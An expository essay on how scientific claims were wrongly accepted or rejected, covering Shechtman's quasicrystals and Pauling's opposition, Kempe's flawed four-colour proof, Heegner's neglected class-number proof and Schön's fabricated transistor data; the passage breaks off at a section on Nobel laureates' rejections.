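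Shechtman faced two years of disbelief before he published anything about the alloy, but other laboratories confirmed his result almost immediately once he published. In the exaggerated popular version, he defended his discovery for years against nearly his whole profession, led by the chemist Linus Pauling. Semmelweis's and Marshall's critics had mostly asked for better evidence, but Shechtman's critics could also cite a correct mathematical proof.

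### The rule against fivefold symmetry

In 1784 the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy proposed that crystals consist of identical units repeated at regular intervals in three directions. From 1912 crystallographers could test this by diffraction. They pass X-rays or electrons through a sample, and the atoms scatter the waves, which reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. A repeating arrangement of atoms produces a pattern of sharp spots. Shechtman (2013) writes in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals* that crystallographers studied hundreds of thousands of crystals over the next seventy years and found none that did not repeat.

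An object has fivefold symmetry if it looks the same after a fifth of a full turn. A regular pentagon has it, but a repeating pattern cannot. Suppose that a lattice, a regularly repeating arrangement of points, looks the same after a turn through the angle $\theta$. Let $v$ be the shortest step, at right angles to the axis of the turn, that moves the whole lattice onto itself. Turn that step through $\theta$ to the left, and turn a copy of it through $\theta$ to the right. Since the lattice looks the same after the turn, each of the new steps also moves the lattice onto itself, and so does one followed by the other. Their sideways parts cancel, leaving a step along the original line:

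$$v_{\text{left}} + v_{\text{right}} = (2\cos\theta)\,v$$

If $2\cos\theta$ were not a whole number, subtracting whole copies of $v$ would leave a repeating step shorter than $v$, which is the shortest. So $2\cos\theta$ must be a whole number, and since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that number can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.

| $2\cos\theta$ | Angle of turn | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 180° | Twofold |
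| −1 | 120° | Threefold |
| 0 | 90° | Fourfold |
| 1 | 60° | Sixfold |
| 2 | 360° | None (a full turn) |

The value of $2\cos\theta$ is about 0.618 for fivefold symmetry, where the angle is 72°, and about 1.618 for tenfold symmetry, where the angle is 36°. Every symmetry above sixfold gives a value between 1 and 2, so a lattice cannot have any of them.

### Order without repetition

The proof needs a shortest repeating step, but a pattern can be perfectly ordered without one. An example is a row of long and short intervals, L and S, that starts as a single L and grows by repeatedly replacing every L with LS and every S with L. This gives L, LS, LSL, LSLLS, LSLLSLSL and so on. The rule determines every interval, but the row never settles into a repeating block. As the row grows, the number of long intervals divided by the number of short ones approaches the golden ratio, $\tau = (1+\sqrt{5})/2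 \approx 1.618$, which is irrational. If a block repeated, the limit would be a ratio of two whole numbers.

Crystallographers knew that repeating structures give sharp spots, and most of them assumed that only repeating structures do. Gratias and Quiquandon (2019), in *Discovery of quasicrystals*, call this a widely accepted fallacy. A simple example shows why it is wrong:

$$f(x) = \cos x + \cos(\sqrt{2}\,x)$$

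A diffraction pattern shows, in effect, which pure waves make up a structure. The function $\cos x + \cos(\sqrt{2}\,x)$ is made of exactly two, so its pattern would have only sharp spots. Yet the function never repeats. It equals 2 only at $x = 0$, because reaching 2 again would require $\sqrt{2}$ to be a fraction, though it comes close, reaching about 1.98 at $x = 24\pi$. Cahn (2001) explains in *Quasicrystals* that a quasicrystal likewise has steps that almost move it onto itself, but the mismatch grows as the step is repeated. The proof against fivefold symmetry therefore does not apply to it.

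Mathematicians had studied such functions since the 1920s, but Shechtman and the metallurgists around him did not know that work.

### What Shechtman saw

Shechtman was on sabbatical from the Technion in Haifa, working at the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). John Cahn, a senior materials scientist there, had invited him to study alloys that form when molten metal cools very fast. Shechtman kept adding manganese to aluminium well past the point where the metal became too brittle to use. A technician, Frank Biancaniello, made the alloy ribbons.

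In a sample with about one manganese atom to six of aluminium, Shechtman counted ten bright spots evenly spaced around the centre of the diffraction pattern. He wrote "10 Fold ???" in his logbook and told himself in Hebrew that there was no such animal, as he recalled in a conversation quoted in Hargittai's *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery*. From other directions the sample gave twofold and threefold patterns. Together these are the symmetries of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, whose fivefold axes look tenfold in a diffraction pattern. The distances between spots were in the golden ratio, which equals $2\cos 36°$, the number that the proof rules out for a lattice.

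Twinning was the obvious explanation for the fivefold pattern. Crystals often grow together at fixed angles, and their diffraction patterns then overlap. In common cubic metals, twins meet at about 70.5°, so five of them arranged like slices of a pie nearly fill a circle and can imitate fivefold symmetry.

Shechtman spent the rest of that day looking for twins. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) describes how he made images from individual spots to see which part of the sample each came from. If the grain had consisted of twins, different spots would have come from different parts of it, but every spot came from the whole grain. He then narrowed the beam to an area 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, too small to hold several twins, and still got the complete pattern. By evening he was sure that twinning was not the cause,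 but he did not know what was.

### Two years of disbelief

One colleague brought Shechtman a textbook to show him that the pattern was impossible. A group leader told him he was a disgrace and asked him to leave the group. Shechtman's 2013 article places the group leader at the Bureau, but an NPR report carried by WSIU describes him as Shechtman's laboratory chief in Israel, so his role and location are uncertain.

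Shechtman also feared for his career because of polywater. In the 1960s Soviet researchers had reported a dense, syrupy form of water that condensed in very thin glass tubes, and many laboratories, including the Bureau's, published papers on it. By the early 1970s it proved to be ordinary water with impurities. "The scandal of polywater was still in the air," he told Riordon, in *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*.

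Shechtman remembered Cahn telling him that the material had something to teach them and challenging him to find out what. Cahn remembered sending him away because he thought the crystals were clearly twins. Twinning was a reasonable first guess for someone who had heard only that a pattern was tenfold. Cahn (2013), in *A celebration of the pioneering work on quasicrystals in France*, adds that Shechtman had shown him only the fivefold pattern. Cahn told Hargittai that they would not have wasted two years if he had seen all the data that day. This is hindsight, but plausible, since he changed his mind when he saw the data in 1984. Semmelweis and Marshall had to wait for new evidence to convince people, but Shechtman already had a good test against twinning, which few of the people who dismissed him seem to have examined.

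Shechtman returned to Israel in 1983 and showed his results to Ilan Blech, his former professor. Blech proposed that the atoms formed icosahedra joined at their edges, all facing the same way but otherwise placed at random. This "icosahedral glass" would be far less dense than the real alloy, but its calculated diffraction peaks matched the positions of those Shechtman had observed.

### The rejection and the rewritten paper

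In the summer of 1984 Shechtman and Blech sent a paper to the *Journal of Applied Physics*, which returned it within two weeks. The editor, Lester Guttman, wrote that it would not reach the most appropriate audience there and that "this is not a comment on the technical quality of your work". He and his reviewer wanted it published where more people would use it. Shechtman and Blech sent a revised version to *Metallurgical Transactions*, which accepted it.

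The paper made a correct claim, but its rejection did not come from anyone judging that claim false, and Guttman may not have noticed it. The paper was a long survey of aluminium–manganese alloys, and Cahn complained that it buried the new material in half a paragraph. He suspected that Shechtman had written it that way to get it past a referee, because nearly everyone had told Shechtman he had found nothing. If so, the earlier disbelief contributed to the rejection by discouraging him from stating his claim plainly.

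Cahn persuaded Shechtman to write a short paper about only the new material, and brought in Denis Gratias, a French crystallographer. They left out Blech's model so that objections to it would not distract readers from the experiment. The National Bureau of Standards' review board then had to approve the paper. Its members feared another polywater and asked local crystallographers to lecture them on why fivefold symmetry was impossible. Cahn's division chief, an old friend, asked why he would ruin a wonderful reputation by signing such a paper. After many meetings, the board approved the paper.

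Shechtman, Blech, Gratias and Cahn sent their paper to *Physical Review Letters* on 7 October 1984, and the journal published it on 12 November. They reported diffraction spots as sharp as those of a crystal, in a pattern that no repeating lattice could explain.

### Levine and Steinhardt

Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt at the University of Pennsylvania had already been working on a theory of such a material. They built on the work of the mathematician Roger Penrose, who found in the 1970s that two shapes of tile can cover a plane without the pattern ever repeating. The British crystallographer Alan Mackay had made an optical mask representing atoms at the corners of a Penrose tiling. Light shone through the mask produced sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Mackay warned in 1981 that such a pattern might turn up in nature and "go unrecognized if unexpected".

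Levine and Steinhardt worked out a three-dimensional version, with planes spaced in the sequence of long and short intervals described above, and calculated its diffraction pattern. They then saw a copy of Shechtman's paper and found that their pattern matched his along the fivefold and threefold directions. Along the twofold direction, theirs had some spots that his lacked, because their model belonged to a slightly different type. Experimenters found that type in other alloys a couple of years later. Levine and Steinhardt published on 24 December 1984 and named the materials quasicrystals.

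The match was strong evidence because they had not built the model to fit Shechtman's data. According to NIST's *The Nobel Moment*, the journal had asked Steinhardt to review Shechtman's paper. If so, one of the paper's referees was among the few people who already thought such a material was possible.

In January 1985 the French physicist André Katz showed mathematicians near Paris a simple way to construct such patterns. The method is to draw a sloping line across graph paper, mark the centre of every square it crosses, and project those centres onto the line. If the slope cannot be written as a fraction, the projected points are separated by long and short gaps in a sequence that never repeats, even though the grid does. Katz and Michel Duneau calculated that structures made this way give sharp diffraction spots. A quasicrystal is similarly a three-dimensional slice through a repeating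 six-dimensional lattice, and such a lattice can have icosahedral symmetry.

Mackay was right that researchers could miss such a material. Steurer (2018) reports in *Quasicrystals* that metallurgists had unknowingly made quasicrystals in studies published in 1956 and 1971. A European professor told Shechtman that he had found the same diffraction pattern on a former student's slide from before 1982. The student had not mentioned it because he expected he would have to stay two more years to study it.

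### Pauling's alternative

Scientists still had good reasons for doubt in 1985. The grains were about a thousandth of a millimetre across, too small for X-ray diffraction, which most crystallographers trusted more than electron diffraction. Rapid cooling had also left flaws that blurred the diffraction spots. Blech's disordered glass or an ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit might have given much the same pattern. Scientists also found it hard to see why atoms would form an order that never repeats, since repeating the lowest-energy arrangement seemed the obvious way to minimise the total energy.

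Pauling had won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and had often succeeded in working out crystal structures by fitting atoms together. In October 1985 he proposed in *Nature* that the new material consisted of twinned cubic crystals whose repeating unit was a cube with 1,168 atoms and edges 2.67 nanometres long. His proposal combined two ideas that Cahn's group had considered separately. Twinning would explain the fivefold symmetry, and the large unit would explain why the pattern lacked the evenly spaced rows of spots that ordinary twins produce. Such a unit allows very many spots, and its atoms could be arranged to make some of those spots too faint to see.

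If this proposal was right, a narrow enough beam would show a single cubic crystal, microscopes would reveal boundaries between the twins, and researchers should eventually find the cubic crystal on its own. Very precise measurements would also show the spots slightly out of place, because a repeating crystal can match the golden ratio only approximately, with fractions such as 8/5 or 13/8.

The 1984 paper had already partly tested the first prediction. Ronald Munro notes in *Quasicrystals* that the fivefold pattern persisted in the smallest region the group examined, about 10 nanometres across, which is less than the width of four of Pauling's cubes. In January 1985 researchers at Vitry, near Paris, took images fine enough to show the spacing of the atomic planes, and Gratias and Quiquandon consider that these ruled out twinning. Gratias was one of the Vitry researchers, but later work supports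 his view. Prodan, Hren and colleagues prefer to describe quasicrystals as a kind of twinning at the smallest scale, but in *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* (2017) they note that nobody ever detected twin boundaries and call Pauling's approach inadequate.

Pauling's best evidence was that his cubic structure fitted the diffraction pattern of a powder, and he put the chance that the structure was wrong at 1 in 10,000. But a powder contains grains facing every way, so its pattern shows each spot's distance from the centre but not its direction. Cahn objected that the structure could not fit the published pattern from a single grain. Several groups replied to Pauling in *Nature* in January 1986, and he went on revising his proposal.

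| Year | Alloy | Atoms in the cube | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Aluminium–manganese | 1,168 | 2.67 nm |
| 1987 | Aluminium–manganese and others | 820 | 2.34 nm |
| 1988 | Aluminium–copper–lithium | 1,012 | 2.57 nm |
| 1991 | Palladium–silicon–uranium | about 12,100 | 5.62 nm |

The last three rows come from Cahn's account and the three Pauling papers it covers: *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987), *Icosahedral quasicrystals as twins of cubic crystals containing large icosahedral clusters* (1988), and *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (1991). Different alloys can have different units, so the changes do not by themselves count against him. In 1988 he also fitted X-ray photographs of single grains, the kind of evidence his first model had failed to explain.

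Pauling's hypothesis became hard to refute once he could choose the size of the cubic unit cell. Each closer fractional approximation to the golden ratio makes the cell's edge about 1.6 times longer, so the cell needs about 4.2 times as many atoms. A large enough cell can therefore imitate a quasicrystal to any given precision. Only more precise measurements could rule out the smaller cells, until the number of atoms required was no longer believable.

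### Larger and better samples

Shechtman's alloy formed ordinary crystals if it cooled slowly, so nobody could grow large quasicrystals from it. French researchers soon found a stable quasicrystal in an alloy of aluminium, copper and lithium. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and his colleagues in Japan found another in an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron, which they could cool slowly to grow large, nearly perfect grains.

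These grains gave much sharper spots than the 1982 alloy. The icosahedral glass could reasonably explain the blurred spots, but it was too disordered to produce spots this sharp, so Shechtman and Blech's original explanation failed as well. Steinhardt, Paul Heiney and their colleagues showed that if the new alloys were actually repeating crystals, each repeating unit would need hundreds of thousands of atoms. Physicists later measured about 1,200 distinct spots from a single grain of the aluminium–copper–iron alloy, and one basic length accounted for all their positions.

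Pauling held his view until he died in 1994. When Hargittai asked him about quasicrystals in 1993, he did not dispute the experiments and said it was not surprising that such crystals existed, but he still considered them twins. He added that his group had reported the first of these materials in 1952 but had not observed its quasicrystals, which others later found.

### How much opposition there was

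Shechtman recalls that within days of publication in 1984, scientists around the world telephoned to say they had made the alloy and seen the same thing. He had described his method in detail so that they could. The American Physical Society's March 1985 meeting had a session on quasicrystals with 13 papers, and researchers worldwide submitted about 300 papers that year. Shechtman gave a hundred lectures in the four years after publication, and in 1987 the society awarded him a prize for new materials.

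Gratias and Quiquandon write that no scientific revolution was ever easier in Europe, and that the opposition came from part of American crystallography, led by Pauling. Cahn agreed that Pauling's influence kept American crystallographers out of the field, although quasicrystals offered them a chance either to make their names or to expose a mistake. European and Asian researchers moved ahead as a result. Researchers have since measured the influence of eminent scientists across many fields, but the evidence for Pauling's influence is mostly testimony from his opponents.

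Their account also understates how widespread the opposition was. Physics Today reports that most crystallographers shared Pauling's suspicion at first, and Munro describes several years of raging controversy. Physicists and mathematicians welcomed quasicrystals quickly, while crystallographers, whose rule they broke, waited for X-ray data. Once they had it, Pauling was almost alone in his opposition. His remark that there were no quasicrystals, only "quasi-scientists", is the best-remembered part of the dispute, but he did not stop Shechtman or his supporters from publishing.

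### A new definition of a crystal

The International Union of Crystallography had defined a crystal as a substance whose atoms, molecules or ions form a regularly ordered, repeating three-dimensional pattern. Shechtman asked the Union to change the definition, but its leaders insisted on X-ray measurements. French and Japanese researchers provided them in 1987, and Shechtman presented them at the Union's meeting in Perth that year. He remembers the response as "OK, Danny, now you are talking."

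The Union set up a committee, which reported in 1991, and published the new definition in 1992. A crystal is now "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning a diagram made up mostly of sharp spots. An aperiodic crystal is one without a repeating three-dimensional lattice. Gratias and Quiquandon attribute the ten-year delay mainly to American opposition, but half of that time passed before anyone had the X-ray data. Asking for those data was reasonable, because sharper measurements distinguished quasicrystals from rival explanations.

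The proof against fivefold symmetry still holds for every structure that repeats. Crystallographers had wrongly assumed that any solid with sharp diffraction spots must repeat, which nobody had proved. Cahn pointed out that the new definition of a crystal is also provisional. It excludes other kinds of order, such as that of a solid his colleagues made by accident in 1987 while trying to produce a quasicrystal. This solid grew from the melt as a crystal does, and its atoms were strongly ordered over short distances, but it looked the same in every direction.

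## Kempe, Heegner and Schön: errors in both directions

Crystallographers had relied for seventy years on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians have also misjudged proofs, although they can check them line by line. In 1879 they accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem by Alfred Kempe. After 1952 they set aside an essentially sound proof by Kurt Heegner of a conjecture that Gauss had made about 150 years earlier. Between 2000 and 2002, physicists accepted transistor experiments for which Hendrik Schön had manipulated or invented much of the data.

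### The four-colour problem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a former student at University College London, noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour, and every country must be in one piece. Guthrie's brother asked the mathematician Augustus De Morgan about it, who could not answer and passed the question on to colleagues.

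The problem attracted little attention until June 1878, when Arthur Cayley asked the London Mathematical Society whether anyone had solved it. Cayley, then at the height of his influence, encouraged Kempe to publish (Crilly 2005, *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem*). Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under Cayley, announced a proof in *Nature* in July 1879 and published it in full in the new *American Journal of Mathematics*.

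Kempe began by showing that every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. By Euler's formula, the number of countries plus the number of points where borders meet equals the number of borders plus two, if the area outside the map counts as a country. It is enough to consider maps on which exactly three borders meet at each point. With $F$ countries and $E$ borders, such a map has $2E/3$ meeting points, so

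$$F + \frac{2E}{3} = E + 2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{2E}{F} = 6 - \frac{12}{F}$$

The left side of the last equation is the average number of borders per country. It is always below six, so some country must have five or fewer.

Kempe then imagined covering that country with a paper patch and extending the surrounding borders until they met at a point on it, which leaves a map with one country fewer. He repeated the step until a single country remained, coloured it, and removed the patches in reverse order, colouring each country as it reappeared. A country with three or fewer neighbours always has a spare colour. The difficulty comes when a country, X, reappears among neighbours that already use all four colours.

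Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, goes through Kempe's answer case by case. The proof is correct when X has four neighbours. Suppose they are, in order, A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). The countries that can be reached from A by stepping only through red and green countries form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never causes a clash, because none of the countries around it is red or green. If the chain doesn't include C, the swap turns A green and leaves red free for X. If it does include C, the chain and X form a ring that separates B from D. The blue and yellow chain that starts at B therefore cannot reach D, and swapping its colours turns B yellow and leaves blue free for X.

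### Heawood's counterexample

With five neighbours and four colours, two neighbours must share a colour. The hard case has A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue) in order around X. If the red and yellow chain from A does not reach C, or the red and green chain from A does not reach D, swapping the colours in that chain frees red for X. Otherwise both chains form rings through X. The red and yellow ring separates B from D, so Kempe could swap blue and green in the chain from B, turning B green. The red and green ring separates E from C, so he could swap blue and yellow in the chain from E, turning E yellow. X would then have no blue neighbours and could be blue.

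Each swap is valid on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map of 25 countries on which doing both fails. On his map, a green country in the blue-green chain from B borders a yellow country in the blue-yellow chain from E, and the swaps turn both countries blue.

The same thing can happen on a much smaller map than Heawood's. The one below has nine countries, including the one that takes up the outside.

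| Country | Neighbours | Colour before | Colour after both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C, D, E | none yet | blue, if the method works |
| A | X, B, E, F, G | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, F | blue | green |
| C | X, B, D, F, H | yellow | yellow |
| D | X, C, E, G, H | green | green |
| E | X, A, D, G | blue | yellow |
| F | A, B, C, G, H | green | blue |
| G | A, D, E, F, H | yellow | blue |
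| H | C, D, F, G | red | red |

The red and yellow chain runs A, G, H, C and the red and green chain runs A, F, H, D, so both rings exist. The swap from B changes B and F, and the swap from E changes E and G, which leaves F and G both blue even though they border each other. Making the swaps one after the other does not help. Once F is blue, the blue and yellow chain from E runs through G and F to C, so swapping it turns X's neighbor C blue.

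The two rings can cross because they share a colour, and here they cross at H, which is red. With four neighbours, one chain is red and green and the other is blue and yellow, so they cannot cross. Theorem of the Day, a mathematics website, points out that the faulty argument has the same structure of cases as the sound one. A reader who had just accepted the four-neighbour case had little reason to check the faulty argument more carefully.

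### Why the proof lasted eleven years

Mathematicians did read Kempe's proof. According to Robin Wilson, a historian of the problem, Cayley's friend J. J. Sylvester had commissioned the paper. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records that William Story read it before publication and made some simplifications. Story also presented the proof at Johns Hopkins University that November. Kempe published two improved versions, but East Tennessee State University's *The Four-Color Theorem* notes that these corrected only minor errors and kept the fatal one. The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait worked on the problem in Edinburgh and made further errors.

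Sipka blames the way Kempe wrote. The paper has 16 diagrams, but they are simple and mostly illustrate definitions. None shows the method applied to a complicated map. The argument is almost entirely in prose, which is pleasant to read but hard to verify.

Readers who tried the method on a map of their own would probably have seen it succeed. Earlier work had shown that it never fails on a map with eight or fewer countries. For *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009) had five groups program the method and run it on Heawood's map, trying hundreds of thousands of orders for removing the countries. On average it failed in between 0.4% and 7% of them, depending on the group's program. Stan Wagon found that the method can also fail on an ordinary map, at Illinois on a map of the 48 contiguous United States with Lake Michigan and the oceans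 added.

Kempe's conclusion was also what people expected. In *On the Colouring of Maps* (1879), Cayley repeated De Morgan's description of it as a theorem known to map-makers, and Kempe wrote, in a sentence quoted by Big Think, that "the experience of the map-makers has not deceived them". Map-makers seem to have had no such experience. In the 1960s the historian Kenneth May looked through atlases in the Library of Congress and found no tendency to minimise the number of colours. Very few of the maps used only four colours, and those usually needed only three.

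The expectation was still correct. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer and a much-developed version of Kempe's chains. The theorem's truth made the flaw in Kempe's proof harder to find, because a sceptic who tried to draw a map that needs five colours could not succeed. Even the nine-country map above can be coloured with four (X and G blue, A and C red, D and F yellow, the rest green). Only someone who tested Kempe's method itself on an awkward map could expose the flaw.

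Kempe's standing may have helped his proof gain acceptance. His supporters nominated him for the Royal Society in November 1879, four months after the announcement, and he became a Fellow in 1881. He had done other respected mathematics, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the proof earned him the election. According to MacTutor, Kempe himself told the London Mathematical Society about the flaw after Heawood's paper appeared, and admitted that he could not repair it. Heawood had meanwhile used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough.

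### Heegner's theorem

A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, apart from the order of the factors. Mathematicians can enlarge the whole numbers by adding the square root of a negative number, and then this property may disappear. If they add $\sqrt{-5}$, for instance, 6 breaks down in two ways:

$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$$

None of the four factors can be factored further. The class number of such a system measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and a class number of one means that factorisation is always unique.

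Gauss knew of nine systems with class number one, those built from the square roots of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. He conjectured that there were no others. In the 1930s Hans Heilbronn proved that there are only finitely many such systems, but his method gave no way to tell when all of them had been found. Heegner claimed in 1952 to have proved that Gauss's list was complete.

His approach was to turn the question into an equation in whole numbers. Caeiro and Darmon describe it as using the theory of complex multiplication, which studies the special values that certain highly symmetric functions take at points belonging to these systems. In a modern version of the argument, simple methods deal with 1, 2 and 7, and every other system with class number one must produce whole numbers $x$ and $y$ such that

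$$2x(x^3+1) = y^2$$

This equation has exactly six solutions, and each belongs to one of the six remaining systems on Gauss's list.

| $x$ | $y$ | System built from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $\sqrt{-3}$ |
| 1 | −2 | $\sqrt{-11}$ |
| −1 | 0 | $\sqrt{-19}$ |
| 2 | −6 | $\sqrt{-43}$ |
| 1 | 2 | $\sqrt{-67}$ |
| 2 | 6 | $\sqrt{-163}$ |

A tenth system would need a seventh solution, and there isn't one.

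The doubtful step was the claim that $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers. Heegner relied on Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, written half a century earlier, for the properties of functions behind this claim, and Weber's book gave incomplete proofs of some of its results. Booher's *Modular Curves and the Class Number One Problem* attributes the dismissal of Heegner's proof to gaps in both his paper and Weber's work.

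### An outsider's paper

Heegner never held a university post. He had worked in electronics for years and turned to mathematics in about 1933. Samuel Patterson, in a review on the mathematics database MaRDI portal, writes that Heegner remained an outsider among Berlin's mathematicians, seems to have lived in considerable poverty after the war and was seriously ill around 1950, probably from a stroke. He was 58 when *Mathematische Zeitschrift* published his paper. Leading number theorists, including Edmund Landau, Erich Hecke and Carl Ludwig Siegel, had worked on the problem.

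A specialist in 1952 therefore had reason to doubt Heegner's paper. It came from an unknown author, claimed to settle a famous problem, was hard to follow and relied on a step that nobody had fully proved. Specialists could reasonably decline to count it as a proof while that step was unproved, but they were wrong to treat the gap as if it could not be closed. The journal had already accepted the paper, so the false rejection came from the field.

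In 1966 and 1967 Alan Baker and Harold Stark solved the problem independently, Baker by entirely different means. Stark's proof had much in common with Heegner's, though he regarded the two as distinct. Max Deuring published his own version of Heegner's argument in 1968. In 1969 Stark showed exactly what the gap in Heegner's paper was and justified the disputed step, while Bryan Birch returned to the functions in Weber's book. According to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*, they judged the work sound. Heegner had died in 1965, "before anyone really understood what he had done", according to one account quoted in Kris Yotam's wiki's *Stark–Heegner theorem*.

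Lack of expertise cannot fully explain the neglect, although Birch later said that in 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's *Algebra* well enough to appreciate the achievement. Deuring had worked on the class number problem in the 1930s, remained active, and produced his version of the proof within about two years of the new solutions. It seems likely that experts could have repaired the proof in the 1950s if they had thought it worth the time. They had much more reason to read Heegner's paper once Baker and Stark had shown that its conclusion was right.

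The theorem is no longer in doubt. *CM fibers of Shimura parametrizations and thirteen proofs of the class number* (2026) adds a family of new proofs. Birch developed Heegner's ideas into Heegner points, now an important tool in number theory.

### Schön's transistors

Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist at Bell Labs, reported one breakthrough after another with electronic devices made from organic materials. At his peak he published a paper about every eight days. He claimed to have made a field-effect transistor from a single molecule. This kind of transistor uses the voltage on one electrode to draw electric charge into a thin layer of material, which switches a current on or off. Times Higher Education lists the first plastic superconductor and an organic laser among his other results, and reports that some scientists thought he was certain to win a Nobel Prize.

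*Nature* and *Science* accepted many of these papers. Bell Labs was renowned for device physics, and Schön had respected co-authors, among them Bertram Batlogg. The results were spectacular, but they were the kind of progress physicists hoped for. A transistor made of one molecule looked like the natural end of decades of shrinking components, and Fischer's *Fakethrough* (2024) describes how the work seemed to promise a revolution in computing. Referees also saw only the finished figures. They could check whether the curves looked as theory predicted, and Schön's did.

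Bell Labs managers learned of some problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001. Cherry Murray, the director of physical science research, told *Physics Today* that managers had attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping (*Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*). In April and May 2002, outside physicists, including Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell, noticed that Schön had used the same data in figures that were supposed to show different experiments.

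Identical noise in Schön's curves for different materials exposed his fraud without anyone having to build a transistor. Every electrical measurement has small random fluctuations, and two experiments can follow the same overall curve but will not have the same fluctuations. As a simplified example, suppose a curve has 20 points and noise puts each of them in one of ten equally likely positions. A second experiment would reproduce the whole pattern by chance once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

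Schön called the duplicated figures a clerical error and offered replacements, according to Salon (2002), and told *Science* that he had done nothing wrong. Bell Labs appointed a committee of five under Malcolm Beasley, a physicist at Stanford.

### The Beasley report

The committee investigating Schön received allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors and selected 24 allegations to examine in detail. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) sorted these into three groups: substituted data, data more precise than a real experiment could yield, and results that contradicted known physics. They found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16. Two others had no clear connection with publications, and the remaining six were troubling but lacked compelling evidence.

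Schön had reused whole sets of data, single curves and parts of curves to represent different materials. In some figures he had plotted mathematical functions in place of measurements. He admitted many of these practices and said he had wanted a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. In the clearest case, a figure on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene showed identical curves several times, and the committee concluded that they could not be real data.

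Nobody could check Schön's experiments afterwards. He had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. Every device had been damaged or thrown away, and the equipment that had produced his unparalleled results no longer did so. With minor exceptions, he had built and measured everything alone, and no co-author had witnessed any of the most important results. The committee therefore said that it could not directly confirm or refute his physical claims, although it could say that the published evidence for many of them was worthless.

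The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It was harder to judge whether they had taken enough responsibility for checking the work, because physicists had no agreed standard for this. The committee concluded that most had met their responsibilities and left one case open. Each co-author could assume that someone else had seen the experiment, and so could a referee reading a long list of names.

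### What each judge relied on

| | Kempe | Heegner | Schön |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | False acceptance of a proof | False rejection of a proof | False acceptance of data |
| Clarity | Very readable | Hard to follow | Clean, convincing figures |
| Reputation | Cayley's former student, invited to publish | Unknown outsider | Bell Labs, respected co-authors |
| Agreement with expectation | Expected result | Expected result | Striking, but hoped for |
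| Rechecking | Nobody tested the method on a hard map | Nobody repaired the gap | Nobody else saw the key experiments |
| Time to correction | 11 years | About 15 years | About 2 years |

Clarity was a major reason that readers accepted Kempe's and Schön's false claims. Psychologists call ease of understanding fluency, and people can easily mistake following an argument for having checked it. Kempe's readers could follow every sentence, and Schön's could see at a glance what each graph meant. If Kempe had written less clearly, someone might have had to draw the difficult case. The same habit worked against Heegner, whose readers seem to have taken his paper's difficulty as a sign that it was wrong.

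Agreement with expectation supports a paper's conclusion much more than its argument. It still deserves some weight when judging a proof, because a false theorem cannot have a valid proof. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a theorem is true, and knows that only 40% of the proofs offered for true theorems of that difficulty are valid. A new proof then has a 38% chance of being valid before anyone reads it. A reader who is also 95% sure of the proof has not considered whether the argument holds, which is what a referee is there to check. In Schön's case the agreement was misleading, because he had drawn some of his curves to match the theory.

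Heegner's result was also the expected one, so agreement with expectation doesn't explain his treatment. Kempe's paper was clearer, his reputation was better, and people thought his problem was easier. Landau and Siegel had not settled the class number problem, whereas few mathematicians had tried hard at map colouring by 1879, so a short solution by Kempe, a barrister, did not seem strange. Three cases cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, particularly as Kempe had all of them.

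Schön's papers were discredited soonest because many laboratories wanted to build on them, so people looked closely at his figures. Some physicists took this as proof that science corrects itself, but McEuen said that if Schön had been "a little less blatant, he could have succeeded", and called that terrifying. His worry is plausible, because the repeated figures prompted the investigation, and Schön could have avoided repeating them by generating fresh noise for each one. Other laboratories would still have failed to make the devices work, but they might have blamed their own technique for years.

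A published correction doesn't always reach everyone either. In 1896, six years after Heawood's paper, the Belgian mathematician Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the error in Kempe's proof again, apparently unaware that anyone had found it before him.

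## How often reviewers turn away novel work that proves good

Famous rejections cannot show how often reviewers are wrong, because people remember the rejected claims that later succeeded. To estimate the rate, researchers have collected Nobel laureates' accounts of rejection, followed papers that journals turned down, and compared how reviewers treat novel and familiar work. They found that journals sort papers fairly well on average but can reject the most successful ones. Their findings on novelty conflict, partly because they define it differently. None of them checked whether the rejected claims were true. Most counted how many later papers cited a work, which measures how much other scientists used it.

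### Nobel laureates' own accounts

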